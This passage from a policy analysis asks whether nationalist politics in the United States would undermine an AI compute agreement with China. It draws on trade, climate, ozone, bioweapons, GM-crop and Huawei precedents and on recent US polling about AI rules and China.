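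The USMCA runs for 16 years, and its members can extend it at a review after six. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to do so, according to Xinhua's *U.S. leaves USMCA renewal on hold, remains open to Mexico, Canada talks* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, cited the agreement's "shortcomings" and American trade deficits with Canada and Mexico. The three countries must now review the agreement every year, according to Van Dyk's *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’* (2026), which uses Canada's name for the deal. It will end in 2036 unless they agree to extend it. Mendoza (2026) reports in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that by November the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods.

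Nationalist pressure therefore made the USMCA stricter and won it unusually wide support in the United States, but also made the agreement unreliable. Canada and Mexico had made concessions largely to secure predictable access to the American market, which they did not get. Chinese negotiators will have noticed, and in talks on AI they might ask for more in advance or offer only concessions they could quickly reverse.

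### Climate: two exits from Paris and one from the convention

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and sets no penalty for missing that target. American politics is one reason for this weakness. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries such as China. Obama avoided a Senate vote by joining Paris as an executive agreement, which Venkatesh describes as replacing legal obligations with pledges.

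The weaker terms didn't satisfy nationalists. When Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, he said, "I was elected to represent the citizens of Pittsburgh, not Paris." He framed the agreement as a sovereignty issue, although the United States had set its own target. The agreement's notice period delayed the exit until November 2020, and Biden rejoined three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his new term. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

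That same month he also decided to leave the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty that underlies the Paris Agreement. The exit is due in 2027. The convention sets no binding limits on emissions and mainly requires rich countries to report regularly. The United States had already missed the April 2025 deadline for its yearly emissions report.

Leaving the UN climate convention may be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can belong to the agreement. Biden rejoined Paris with a signature, but the next president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would take a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. At COP31, the UN climate talks held in Turkey in November 2026, visiting Democrats promised that the United States would return "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America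 is all in' at COP31*).

#### Did other countries follow?

No other country left the Paris Agreement after the first US withdrawal. When Trump announced it, only Syria and Nicaragua had not signed the agreement, and both joined within months.

Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate tested whether the second American withdrawal would change opinion abroad by surveying people in Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is a Trump ally and had considered leaving too. In Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), they report that news of the American exit had no meaningful effect on Argentines' support for the agreement, but support did fall among those who read that Argentina itself might leave. In the United States, Republican support for the agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower after Trump's announcement than before. Voters seem to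 follow their own leader on such questions much more than a foreign one.

#### Did their commitments weaken?

The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement didn't noticeably reduce other countries' ambitions. In September 2020, weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Xi promised that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. In December the European Union raised its 2030 target for emissions cuts from 40% to 55%.

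The second withdrawal coincided with weaker results. Only 13 of the agreement's 195 members met the February 2025 deadline for new targets. China later promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035, which many analysts thought too little. Nevitt (2026) expected people to judge COP31 mainly by who took the United States' place (*COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*). The talks ended without agreement on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). It's hard to know how much of this to blame on Trump, since governments were also worried about wars and energy prices.

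American influence is clearer in shipping. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization met to adopt a charge on ships' emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the meeting voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Trump probably did more damage to climate cooperation by pressuring other countries than by setting a bad example.

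#### Why Bolsonaro's Brazil stayed

Jair Bolsonaro also suggested leaving the Paris Agreement when he ran for president of Brazil in 2018, but he never did. Brazilian farm exporters feared losing customers in Europe. The European Union was finishing a trade deal with Brazil and its neighbours, and in June 2019 Emmanuel Macron said he wouldn't sign it if Brazil left the Paris Agreement. Bolsonaro promised to stay, and the two sides announced the trade deal a day later. This fits Meibauer's theory, since Brazil needed European markets and nobody had similar leverage over the United States.

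Brazil stayed in the Paris Agreement under Bolsonaro, but it weakened its climate target and deforestation rose. In August 2019 Bolsonaro dismissed the head of the national space institute after a dispute over satellite data on deforestation. In the year to July 2021 the Amazon lost about 13,000 square kilometres of forest, the most in 15 years. Brazil also raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions, the baseline for its target, from 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. It still promised a 43% cut by 2030, but the higher baseline allowed it to emit about 1.6 billion tonnes that year instead of 1.2 billion.

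A government could do the same with a limit on AI by changing how it counts chips or computation. Outsiders could check Brazil's forests by satellite, but they can't count the chips inside a data centre that way.

### Is an AI agreement more like trade or climate?

A compute agreement resembles the Paris Agreement more than the USMCA in who benefits and who bears the costs. Everyone, including foreigners, would share its main benefit, a lower risk of disaster. The costs would start immediately and fall on particular companies.

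| | USMCA | Paris Agreement | Compute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main winners in the United States | Some car workers, dairy farmers and exporters | Nearly everyone, mostly later | Nearly everyone, if the danger is real |
| Main losers in the United States | Some carmakers and car buyers | Coal, oil and gas companies, their workers, and some energy users | AI companies, chipmakers and their investors |
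| If the United States leaves | Canada and Mexico lose secure access to their largest market | The others can carry on | China has little reason to continue |

AI's resemblance to climate change is discouraging, because populists tend to distrust experts who warn of a danger that ordinary people can't yet see. Trump called climate change a "hoax" long before he used the word about AI.

Climate policy threatened to eliminate miners' jobs and raise drivers' fuel bills, so populists could present it as something the elite was doing to the people. But limits on frontier AI would mainly hurt rich companies that populists already attack, so nationalist support for them is easier to imagine than it was for the Paris Agreement. That support wouldn't last if the limits began to threaten pension funds or construction jobs, or if voters came to believe that China was cheating.

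An American exit would also do far more harm to an AI agreement than it did to the Paris Agreement. Von Borzyskowski studied withdrawals from 532 international organisations over about a century and found that they didn't generally end the organisation, though the exit of founding members could hasten its end. A compute agreement between two rivals could hardly survive if either left, whereas the Paris Agreement has nearly 200 members and survived losing one.

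Senate approval wouldn't necessarily stop a president from leaving an agreement. The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, and Trump still ordered the US to leave it without asking the Senate. Farmers and manufacturers who would lose money if the USMCA ended have given it better protection, and Trump has kept it in force while undermining it. Some agreements on shared dangers have used trade rules to create similar interests. For example, the Montreal Protocol on ozone restricted trade with countries outside it.

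A compute agreement would need its own defenders in American business, most likely chipmakers. If China accepted inspections in return for the right to buy more advanced chips, Nvidia would lose sales whenever the agreement broke down, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for the agreement. Bannon's quarantine would remove that reason, because Nvidia would have no such sales to lose.

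## How did sovereignty objections affect earlier agreements on dangerous technologies?

Appeals to national independence have had very different results in past disputes over technology. Ronald Reagan disliked foreign rules but backed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and had the kind of business support that a compute agreement would need. In 2001, George W. Bush's administration rejected inspections for biological weapons. Hostility to foreign seed companies helped produce a treaty on genetically modified crops, and suspicion of the Chinese company Huawei led American allies to exclude it from their 5G phone networks.

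### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 but kept using them for other purposes. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

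The clearest sovereignty objection came in 1985 from Allen Wallis, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. The United States was about to sign the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that mainly promised joint research. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, Wallis (1985) urged Secretary of State George Shultz not to sign. He feared an international scientific "authority" that would stop scientists in different countries from checking one another's work. He also suspected American regulators of using international rules to "circumvent and override U.S. policy", which was to deregulate. The administration had already refused to sign a treaty on the law of the sea, but it signed the Vienna Convention.

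By 1987 negotiators were discussing cuts in CFCs. The opponents in Reagan's cabinet, led by the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, talked less about sovereignty than about cost, scientific doubt and whether other countries would join. They hardly objected to outside monitoring. The Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, unanimously wanted "strong provisions for monitoring, reporting, and enforcement", along with votes weighted towards the biggest producers and users. Its members disagreed over how far to cut CFCs after an initial freeze. Reagan saw their options on 24 June and took the State Department's side on every disputed point.

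His own economists had made that easier. According to National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the Council of Economic Advisers calculated in May 1987 that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, gives separate estimates from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in 1985 dollars:

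| | United States acts alone | Worldwide protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $65 | $170 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 (15.7% without controls) | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 (50% without controls) | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone would have only delayed the damage, but the delay would still have been worth far more than it cost. The estimates include cancers as far ahead as 2165 and discount future benefits only lightly, so there is some reason to doubt the exact figures. Even if the benefits were a tenth as large, the protocol would still have been well worth its cost.

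The chemical firms had their own reasons to support it. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had dismissed the ozone theory as speculation in the 1970s. By 1986 American producers were making progress on substitutes, and DuPont backed an international freeze. Substitutes would sell better if foreign rivals had to give up CFCs too. Failed talks would also have been worse for the firms, because the courts would probably have made the EPA restrict CFCs in the United States anyway while European competitors kept producing them.

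The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to freeze their production and use of CFCs and then halve them by 1998. Poorer countries got a ten-year delay. Governments reported their own figures, and inspectors had no right to enter factories. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out. The White House (1987) had told its negotiators to make sure no country could "profit from not participating". The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and every country has now ratified it.

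Sunstein's explanation is that the United States had much to gain and little to lose. If that is right, the protocol offers little guidance on winning over nationalists when an agreement is expensive. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, instead interprets the episode as a competition between two American nationalisms, one aimed at keeping the country free of foreign rules and the other at making foreigners live under American ones. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since exporting American rules was profitable. Britain, whose chemical company ICI exported CFCs, was among the strongest opponents of deep cuts.

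### The Biological Weapons Convention protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to make or keep biological weapons but created no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and visits by foreign inspectors. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes.

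Mahley's case was only partly about sovereignty. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any participant, and so had the most secrets to lose to foreign visitors. He complained that parts of the draft ignored what the Senate would need to ratify it. Iran and others wanted to abolish American controls on exports to suspect countries, and he refused to let the protocol weaken them.

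Drug companies had a narrower complaint. They worried that inspectors would steal trade secrets, such as a valuable strain of bacteria, or damage the reputation of an innocent factory. According to Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, the industry's trade association supported annual declarations, as well as investigations where there was evidence of a violation. It opposed only visits to sites not accused of a violation. Together with the Federation of American Scientists, which supported those visits, it asked that site managers rather than the government decide what inspectors could see.

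Mahley's other argument was that inspection wouldn't work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Countries would declare some of them, and inspectors would visit a random few of those. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be used for weapons work, so even the most intrusive visits might find nothing conclusive. Ward (2004) adds in *The BWC Protocol* that equipment in a single room could produce enough germs for a devastating attack. This is the strongest of the three arguments, and people could accept it without caring about sovereignty.

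The draft called for only limited inspections. States would declare their most relevant sites each year and accept some random visits and visits to clear up questions. An executive council could vote to send investigators to a suspect site. On ordinary visits, the host government would control access and visitors couldn't take samples. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, complained that American negotiators had demanded many of these limits and then called the draft too weak. She had campaigned for the protocol, but she had a good point about trade secrets. The United States had already accepted stricter inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the effect on American sites "should be manageable".

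The argument about military secrets was more convincing. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. The government clearly had secrets to keep from inspectors. The factory also showed how easily a real weapons maker could escape notice, which supported the doubts about inspection.

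More than 50 countries had just endorsed the draft as the basis for a decision, but the talks collapsed after Mahley's speech. Two decades later the convention still had no inspectors. The ban itself survived, and the United States continued to support it.

Ward, who had been deputy head of the American delegation, argues that the protocol would have failed anyway because every participant had to agree. Russia wanted to define quantities of germs that a state could hold without suspicion. Russia and China both opposed investigations of unusual disease outbreaks like the one in Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. Rosenberg replies that these countries had objected without rejecting the draft outright, and that American resistance gave them cover. Ward had reason to defend his own government, but the need for unanimity makes his argument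 hard to dismiss. On either account, objections to foreign investigators were a major reason the protocol failed, and several came from outside the United States.

### Genetically modified crops and the Cartagena Protocol

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Critics feared that the crops would spread their new genes to wild plants, harm insects or make food unsafe. Large scientific reviews have since found no evidence that the GM foods on sale are more dangerous to eat than other foods, though some of the environmental worries were more reasonable. The treaty therefore addressed a danger that many experts thought was small.

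Much of the opposition targeted companies, especially the American firm Monsanto. In Karnataka, in southern India, farmers burned Monsanto's trial cotton in 1998 under the slogan "Cremate Monsanto". José Bové, a French sheep farmer, helped destroy a store of GM maize seed that year and became famous for defending French food against multinationals. African delegates at a UN meeting protested that giant companies were using pictures of hungry people from their countries to sell the technology. The peasant movement Via Campesina demanded "food sovereignty", which it defined as a people's right to decide how to feed itself. These campaigners were mostly on the left, but their complaint that foreign companies were taking over something that belonged to the nation resembles Steve Bannon's complaint about Silicon Valley.

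Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000, an exporter of GM seeds must get the importing country's informed consent before the first shipment. The importer can refuse even if the evidence of harm is uncertain. The rules are looser for grain meant for food or animal feed because exporting countries insisted on it. At first, those shipments needed only a label saying that they "may contain" GM organisms.

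The protocol asks importing countries to give up very little and strengthens their right to refuse imports, as a defender of national sovereignty would want. The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay blocked an earlier draft at a meeting in Cartagena in 1999. They gave way a year later, after winning looser rules for grain, but only Uruguay eventually joined. The United States couldn't have joined, because the protocol is open only to members of the UN biodiversity convention, which the Senate never approved.

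More than 170 countries are now members, but the protocol did little to limit the technology. By 2019 farmers were growing GM crops on about 190 million hectares, over 90% in the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India. Brazil and India are members, so joining the protocol didn't require a country to give up the crops. The protocol also gave importers little protection in trade disputes. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about Europe's delays in approving GM crops, and in 2006 a panel ruled mostly in their favour. The panel declined to take the protocol into account because the complainants hadn't joined.

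Anger at companies seems to have strengthened an agreement that was already under negotiation. The biodiversity convention had told governments in 1992 to consider such a protocol, and they agreed in 1995 to negotiate one, before most of the protests. European farmers also had commercial reasons to keep out cheap American crops, and the 1996 scandal over mad cow disease had already destroyed many Europeans' trust in food regulators. Anger at Monsanto probably mattered most near the end. In June 1999 five European governments said they would block new approvals of GM crops until stricter rules were in place, and the European Union then pushed harder for importers' right to refuse such crops.

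### Huawei and 5G

The fourth case began with Western officials' fear that China could use Huawei's 5G equipment to spy on other countries or shut down their mobile networks in a crisis. The equipment was cheap and advanced, but a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to help the country's intelligence services. The officials published little evidence that Huawei had spied or shut down networks.

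Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G network in August 2018, and the Trump administration then pressed other allies to do the same. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, presented the campaign as a way to keep the Chinese Communist Party out of citizens' private data. In Britain, 38 Conservative members of parliament rebelled against the government in March 2020 because it had decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the network. Their leader, Iain Duncan Smith, had also campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union.

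Since 2010, British intelligence officials had overseen a centre in Banbury, funded by Huawei, that examined the company's equipment and software. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects but didn't blame the Chinese state for them. It said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. British officials had access to Huawei's code, but that didn't settle the political argument.

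The dispute over Huawei's 5G equipment produced no treaty. Officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague in 2019 and agreed on non-binding principles, including that countries should consider the laws of a supplier's home country. The European Union followed with a list of recommended measures, and the United States claimed that more than 50 countries had joined its "Clean Network". Each government then made its own rules. Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Sweden banned Huawei in 2020, and China Mobile soon cut the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a major 5G contract from about 11% to about 2%. Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia kept buying from Huawei, which was still the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment in 2024.

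American coercion explains some of this better than shared nationalism does. Britain reversed its decision in July 2020, two months after the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials said they could no longer vouch for equipment built with untested replacements. Ericsson and Nokia could supply 5G equipment instead, which made excluding Huawei practical, much as DuPont's substitutes made the Montreal Protocol practical. But Australia acted before the main American campaign, and the rebels in the British parliament weren't following orders from Washington.

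### Limits, inspectors and blocs

| Case | What it asked of states | Outside checks | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Cut their own production and use of CFCs | Governments' own reports | Every country |
| Biological weapons protocol | Open their laboratories, under a ban they had already accepted | Visits and investigations | Nobody, because the talks failed |
| Cartagena Protocol | Let importers refuse GM seeds | Governments' own reports | More than 170 countries, but few of the biggest exporters |
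| Exclusion of Huawei | Keep a Chinese supplier out of their networks | None in common | Mainly the United States and its allies |

If sovereignty objections are mainly to intrusive verification, nationalists should tolerate limits as long as no foreigner comes to check compliance. The biological weapons case fits, since the Bush administration kept the ban and refused the visits. The Montreal case partly fits, because the monitoring that Reagan's cabinet welcomed consisted of paperwork. But Wallis objected to a research treaty that had neither limits nor inspectors, because he thought foreign officials would gain influence over American policy.

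Intrusive inspections don't always prevent agreement either. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, although it allowed inspections of American chemical plants. Mahley explained that chemical weapons need a fairly small number of recognisable factories, which inspectors can visit regularly. The American chemical industry had also helped to write the rules on access. Inspections seem to survive sovereignty objections when they would probably catch cheating and the companies concerned can accept them. Inspections of AI chips might catch cheating at large data centres, but probably not at small hidden ones.

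In both American cases, the United States had accepted much of the limit before it signed the agreement. It renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, and banned most CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol. So these cases can't show that nationalists would accept a limit on something their government badly wants, as the Trump administration wants advanced AI.

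The earlier agreements do suggest how nationalist opponents of AI companies could help without asking for a treaty. If they won strict rules at home, American companies would have reason to want the same rules for their Chinese competitors, as CFC producers did for theirs. But the companies could instead demand repeal, citing the race with China. They would be more tempted to do this than DuPont was, because DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs and an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more powerful model.

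There is less evidence about blocs. The disputes over Monsanto and Huawei both divided countries largely into sellers and buyers of the technology, but Cartagena's members make up most of the world, so "bloc" describes the Huawei case much better. The exporters might have stayed out of Cartagena even if its supporters had criticised Monsanto less harshly, because joining offered them few benefits and staying out carried little penalty. The Montreal Protocol addressed both problems with trade rules that penalised outsiders and a fund for poorer countries, added in 1990, which helped to bring in China and India.

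Objections about sovereignty can also be objections to unequal terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. Some scholars blame the plan's failure partly on worries about sovereignty, and others on a Soviet belief that it would make America's lead permanent. China could raise a similar objection to an AI agreement that left American chip controls in place.

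None of these movements had quite the same target as today's American nationalists, who are attacking their own country's leading companies. That should make their hostility less divisive internationally, because a limit on OpenAI isn't directed at China. But many of them also want to exclude Chinese technology, and the closest precedent for that is the exclusion of Huawei, which brought the United States and some of its allies closer together. A treaty like the Cartagena Protocol would be no better for frontier risks if the United States and China stayed out, because an importing country's right to refuse an AI system doesn't protect it from one that escapes control in the country that built it.

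## Do nationalist voters support an AI agreement with China?

Most Republican voters like the idea of Donald Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. But pollsters have rarely told them what the United States would have to accept in return, and answers change a lot when a question includes a drawback. Republicans are also only a rough stand-in for nationalist opponents of AI companies, and none of the surveys below reports that group's views separately.

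### Rules at home or rules for many countries

The best evidence on international AI rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between packages of features instead of judging one feature at a time.

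Each package proposed rules for AI. The rules were meant either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, would be written by either governments or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally. A computer picked these features at random, so a person might choose between national safety rules written by a government and international innovation rules written by firms. Each person chose one package from each of nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

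Because the features varied at random, the international proposals were otherwise the same, on average, as the national ones. If people chose them more often, the international feature was the reason. The table shows how much each change altered the chance that people chose a proposal, in percentage points:

| Change to the proposal | All seven countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
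| Safety instead of innovation | +12.5 | +16.8 | +1.3 |
| Technology firms instead of governments | −2.9 | −2.8 | −10.5 |
| International instead of national rules | +2.9 | +0.4 | −4.0 |

On these figures, Americans would choose a safety rule written by governments about 60% of the time, whether it was national or international. Their preference for international rules over national ones is too small to distinguish from zero. Chinese respondents would choose the national version 58% of the time and the international one 54%. In each of the other five countries, respondents on average preferred international rules. Chinese citizens don't vote on treaties, and people in an autocracy may answer surveys cautiously, so the Chinese result matters less to a negotiator than the American one.

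Left–right ideology made little difference to any of these choices. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for people, and a nationalist could give almost any answer to those questions. They also asked beforehand whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, which is a better guide to nationalism. People who agreed preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference either way.

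So the more nationalist respondents were indifferent to international rules, not opposed to them. That is encouraging for an agreement, but the result combines seven countries and doesn't show what American nationalists think. The survey also described international rules only as "agreed internationally by many countries", so an American could have pictured a pact with Britain and Japan, without Chinese inspections in the United States.

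### A deal on American terms

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 47% of Republican voters strongly supported Trump negotiating an agreement with China and 30% somewhat supported it. Only 9% were opposed, and 14% weren't sure. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May 2026, days before Trump flew to Beijing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for AI safeguards.

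The question was about an unusual agreement, in which Trump would meet China's negotiators and "force them to agree to American rules" on AI. Those rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and make sure America set the global standard. The question didn't mention any limit on American companies or anything China would get.

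In such a deal, China would make almost all the concessions. Anyone who would accept a compromise with China would presumably also accept a complete victory, as would many people who reject compromise. The 77% therefore doesn't show how much Republicans would let Trump concede, which a negotiator needs to know. The group's press release, Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, said under its headline that Republicans wanted Trump to negotiate with China, but left out the part about forcing.

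The order of the questions probably raised support as well. Respondents had already answered eight others, including one about foreign adversaries exploiting AI and two that described Trump's interest in safeguards. The poll is better evidence of what Republicans want from domestic policy. Some 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, and 82% agreed that Big Tech companies shouldn't police themselves.

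### A treaty that would bind the United States

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 for *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It asked whether the United States should work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without human control, and create an international agency to enforce it. Such a treaty would require the United States to give up developing these weapons too. Overall, 74% were in favour, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats.

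Respondents first read a briefing and arguments for and against, which experts on both sides had reviewed. Most supported the treaty, even though between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain the upper hand if America restrained itself. Support had fallen from 81% in the programme's March 2024 survey, but the result is still the best sign that Republican voters don't automatically reject an international body with power over American technology.

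Autonomous weapons are easy to oppose, though. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. A limit on frontier AI would also restrict systems that people use at work or hope will cure diseases, which voters may be less willing to give up.

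Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people who fear a technology want their own army to have it before an enemy does. If so, persuading nationalists that AI is dangerous wouldn't necessarily persuade them to limit it.

### What voters would trade

American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to stop all sales of advanced AI chips to China, surveyed 1,000 registered voters with YouGov on 1–5 May 2026. In the survey, 58% of respondents and 67% of Republicans wanted to prohibit any sale of AI chips to China. But respondents also preferred, by 66% to 12%, that Trump seek a deal in Beijing to increase economic cooperation rather than take a hard line that would separate the two economies further.

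In the survey, 39% of respondents counted as "strong hawks", meaning they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales. Even they preferred an economic deal, by 55% to 24%, although they opposed two of the main things it might contain. People can like the idea of a deal but oppose every likely term, so support for an AI agreement in general is a poor guide to support for its contents.

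People divide more evenly over a specific exchange. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) polled 1,254 adults between 26 May and 3 June and put its questions on China to about half of them. One question described a trade deal in which the United States would ease limits on selling advanced technology with possible military uses, and China would provide rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. Respondents supported the deal by 48% to 44%.

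The two surveys covered different groups and technologies, so the comparison is rough. But some people who oppose selling chips to China might accept it in exchange for something they value. A compute agreement could depend on their support if China wanted chips in return for allowing inspections. Neither survey mentioned inspections, and American voters may care less about access to Chinese data centres than about soybean sales.

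### Safety or beating China

Pollsters more often ask whether AI safety matters more than staying ahead of China, and the wording affects the result. A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, but the question gave them no reason to think it would have drawbacks.

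Politico's *Poll* describes a May 2026 survey that asked people whether to put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if China developed AI faster, or speed first, even if that meant fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement split evenly, at 42% each. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. The stated tradeoff probably explains some of the difference from the Fox result, although Fox polled all voters, who are more cautious than Trump's.

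Americans as a whole lean towards safety even when pollsters mention the risk of falling behind China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. Results were less clear by September. According to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% of respondents in a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind.

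All these questions are about the United States restraining itself alone. An agreement is meant to slow both countries, so that voters don't have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. A MAGA voter who chose speed in order to beat China might accept a limit that also bound Chinese laboratories, or might reject it because they expect China to cheat. The polls can't distinguish these voters, so the share who chose safety isn't evidence of whether voters would support an agreement.

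Voters' support may also depend on who they think is winning the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June and found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI. But only 12% of Americans thought their country was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% weren't sure. In fact, American companies had the strongest models. People who wrongly believe that China is winning may think a freeze would lock in a Chinese lead, and a president could win some of them over just by correcting that mistake.

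### Would China keep its word?

Americans have long doubted that China would comply with an AI agreement. In an older, undated poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep international agreements limiting AI development, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Support for limiting AI development in the United States fell from 66% to 50% after the same respondents considered the threat of China taking the lead, while support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%.

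This poll was taken earlier in the debate, so its exact figures may no longer hold. Distrust of China persists, however. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that on 20–23 November, 28% of Americans called China an enemy and another 32% called it unfriendly.

Voters who distrust China might still support an agreement with inspections, since distrust is a reason to demand them. Few American senators trusted the Soviet Union in 1988, but the Senate approved the INF Treaty, which let each country's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. The older poll's question about compliance didn't mention verification, so some of the 82% of Republicans who expected cheating might have supported an agreement with strict inspections, while others would have seen no point in one. Those who wanted inspections would also have to accept Chinese inspectors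 in the United States, which none of these polls covered.

### Following Trump

Many of these answers probably don't reflect firm opinions. A third of Americans told Pew that they didn't know which country led in AI, and probably few have thought about how to verify a limit on training. Voters tend to take their positions on subjects like this from politicians they trust, as Republicans seem to have done on the Paris Agreement.

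Trump's enthusiasm may already have influenced Republican views of AI. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans in a Harris poll had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. It suggested that Trump's support might be reassuring Republicans. Republicans were also less likely to call the risks of AI very serious (29%, compared with 53% of Democrats) in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18–21 September.

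Nearly all these surveys predate Trump's agreement with Xi to hold regular talks on AI, which Berkowitz (2026) reported on 26 September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Republicans may have warmed to the idea since then. Experiments on hawkish and dovish presidents also suggest that voters forgive a hawk more easily than a dove for conciliating a rival. Most Republican voters would probably accept a modest agreement that Trump signed and called a victory. The same deference would let him reject one without losing much support, so these voters put little pressure on him either way.

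Bannon and other activists might try to turn nationalist voters against an agreement, and the polls can't show whether they would succeed. Voters who identify with MAGA don't necessarily agree with Bannon. In the Ronald Reagan Institute survey, 72% of Republicans and people who leaned Republican called themselves MAGA supporters, so the label is too broad to pick out nationalists. MAGA Republicans also viewed AI more favourably than voters overall, by 57% to 43% in a 2026 Fox News poll.

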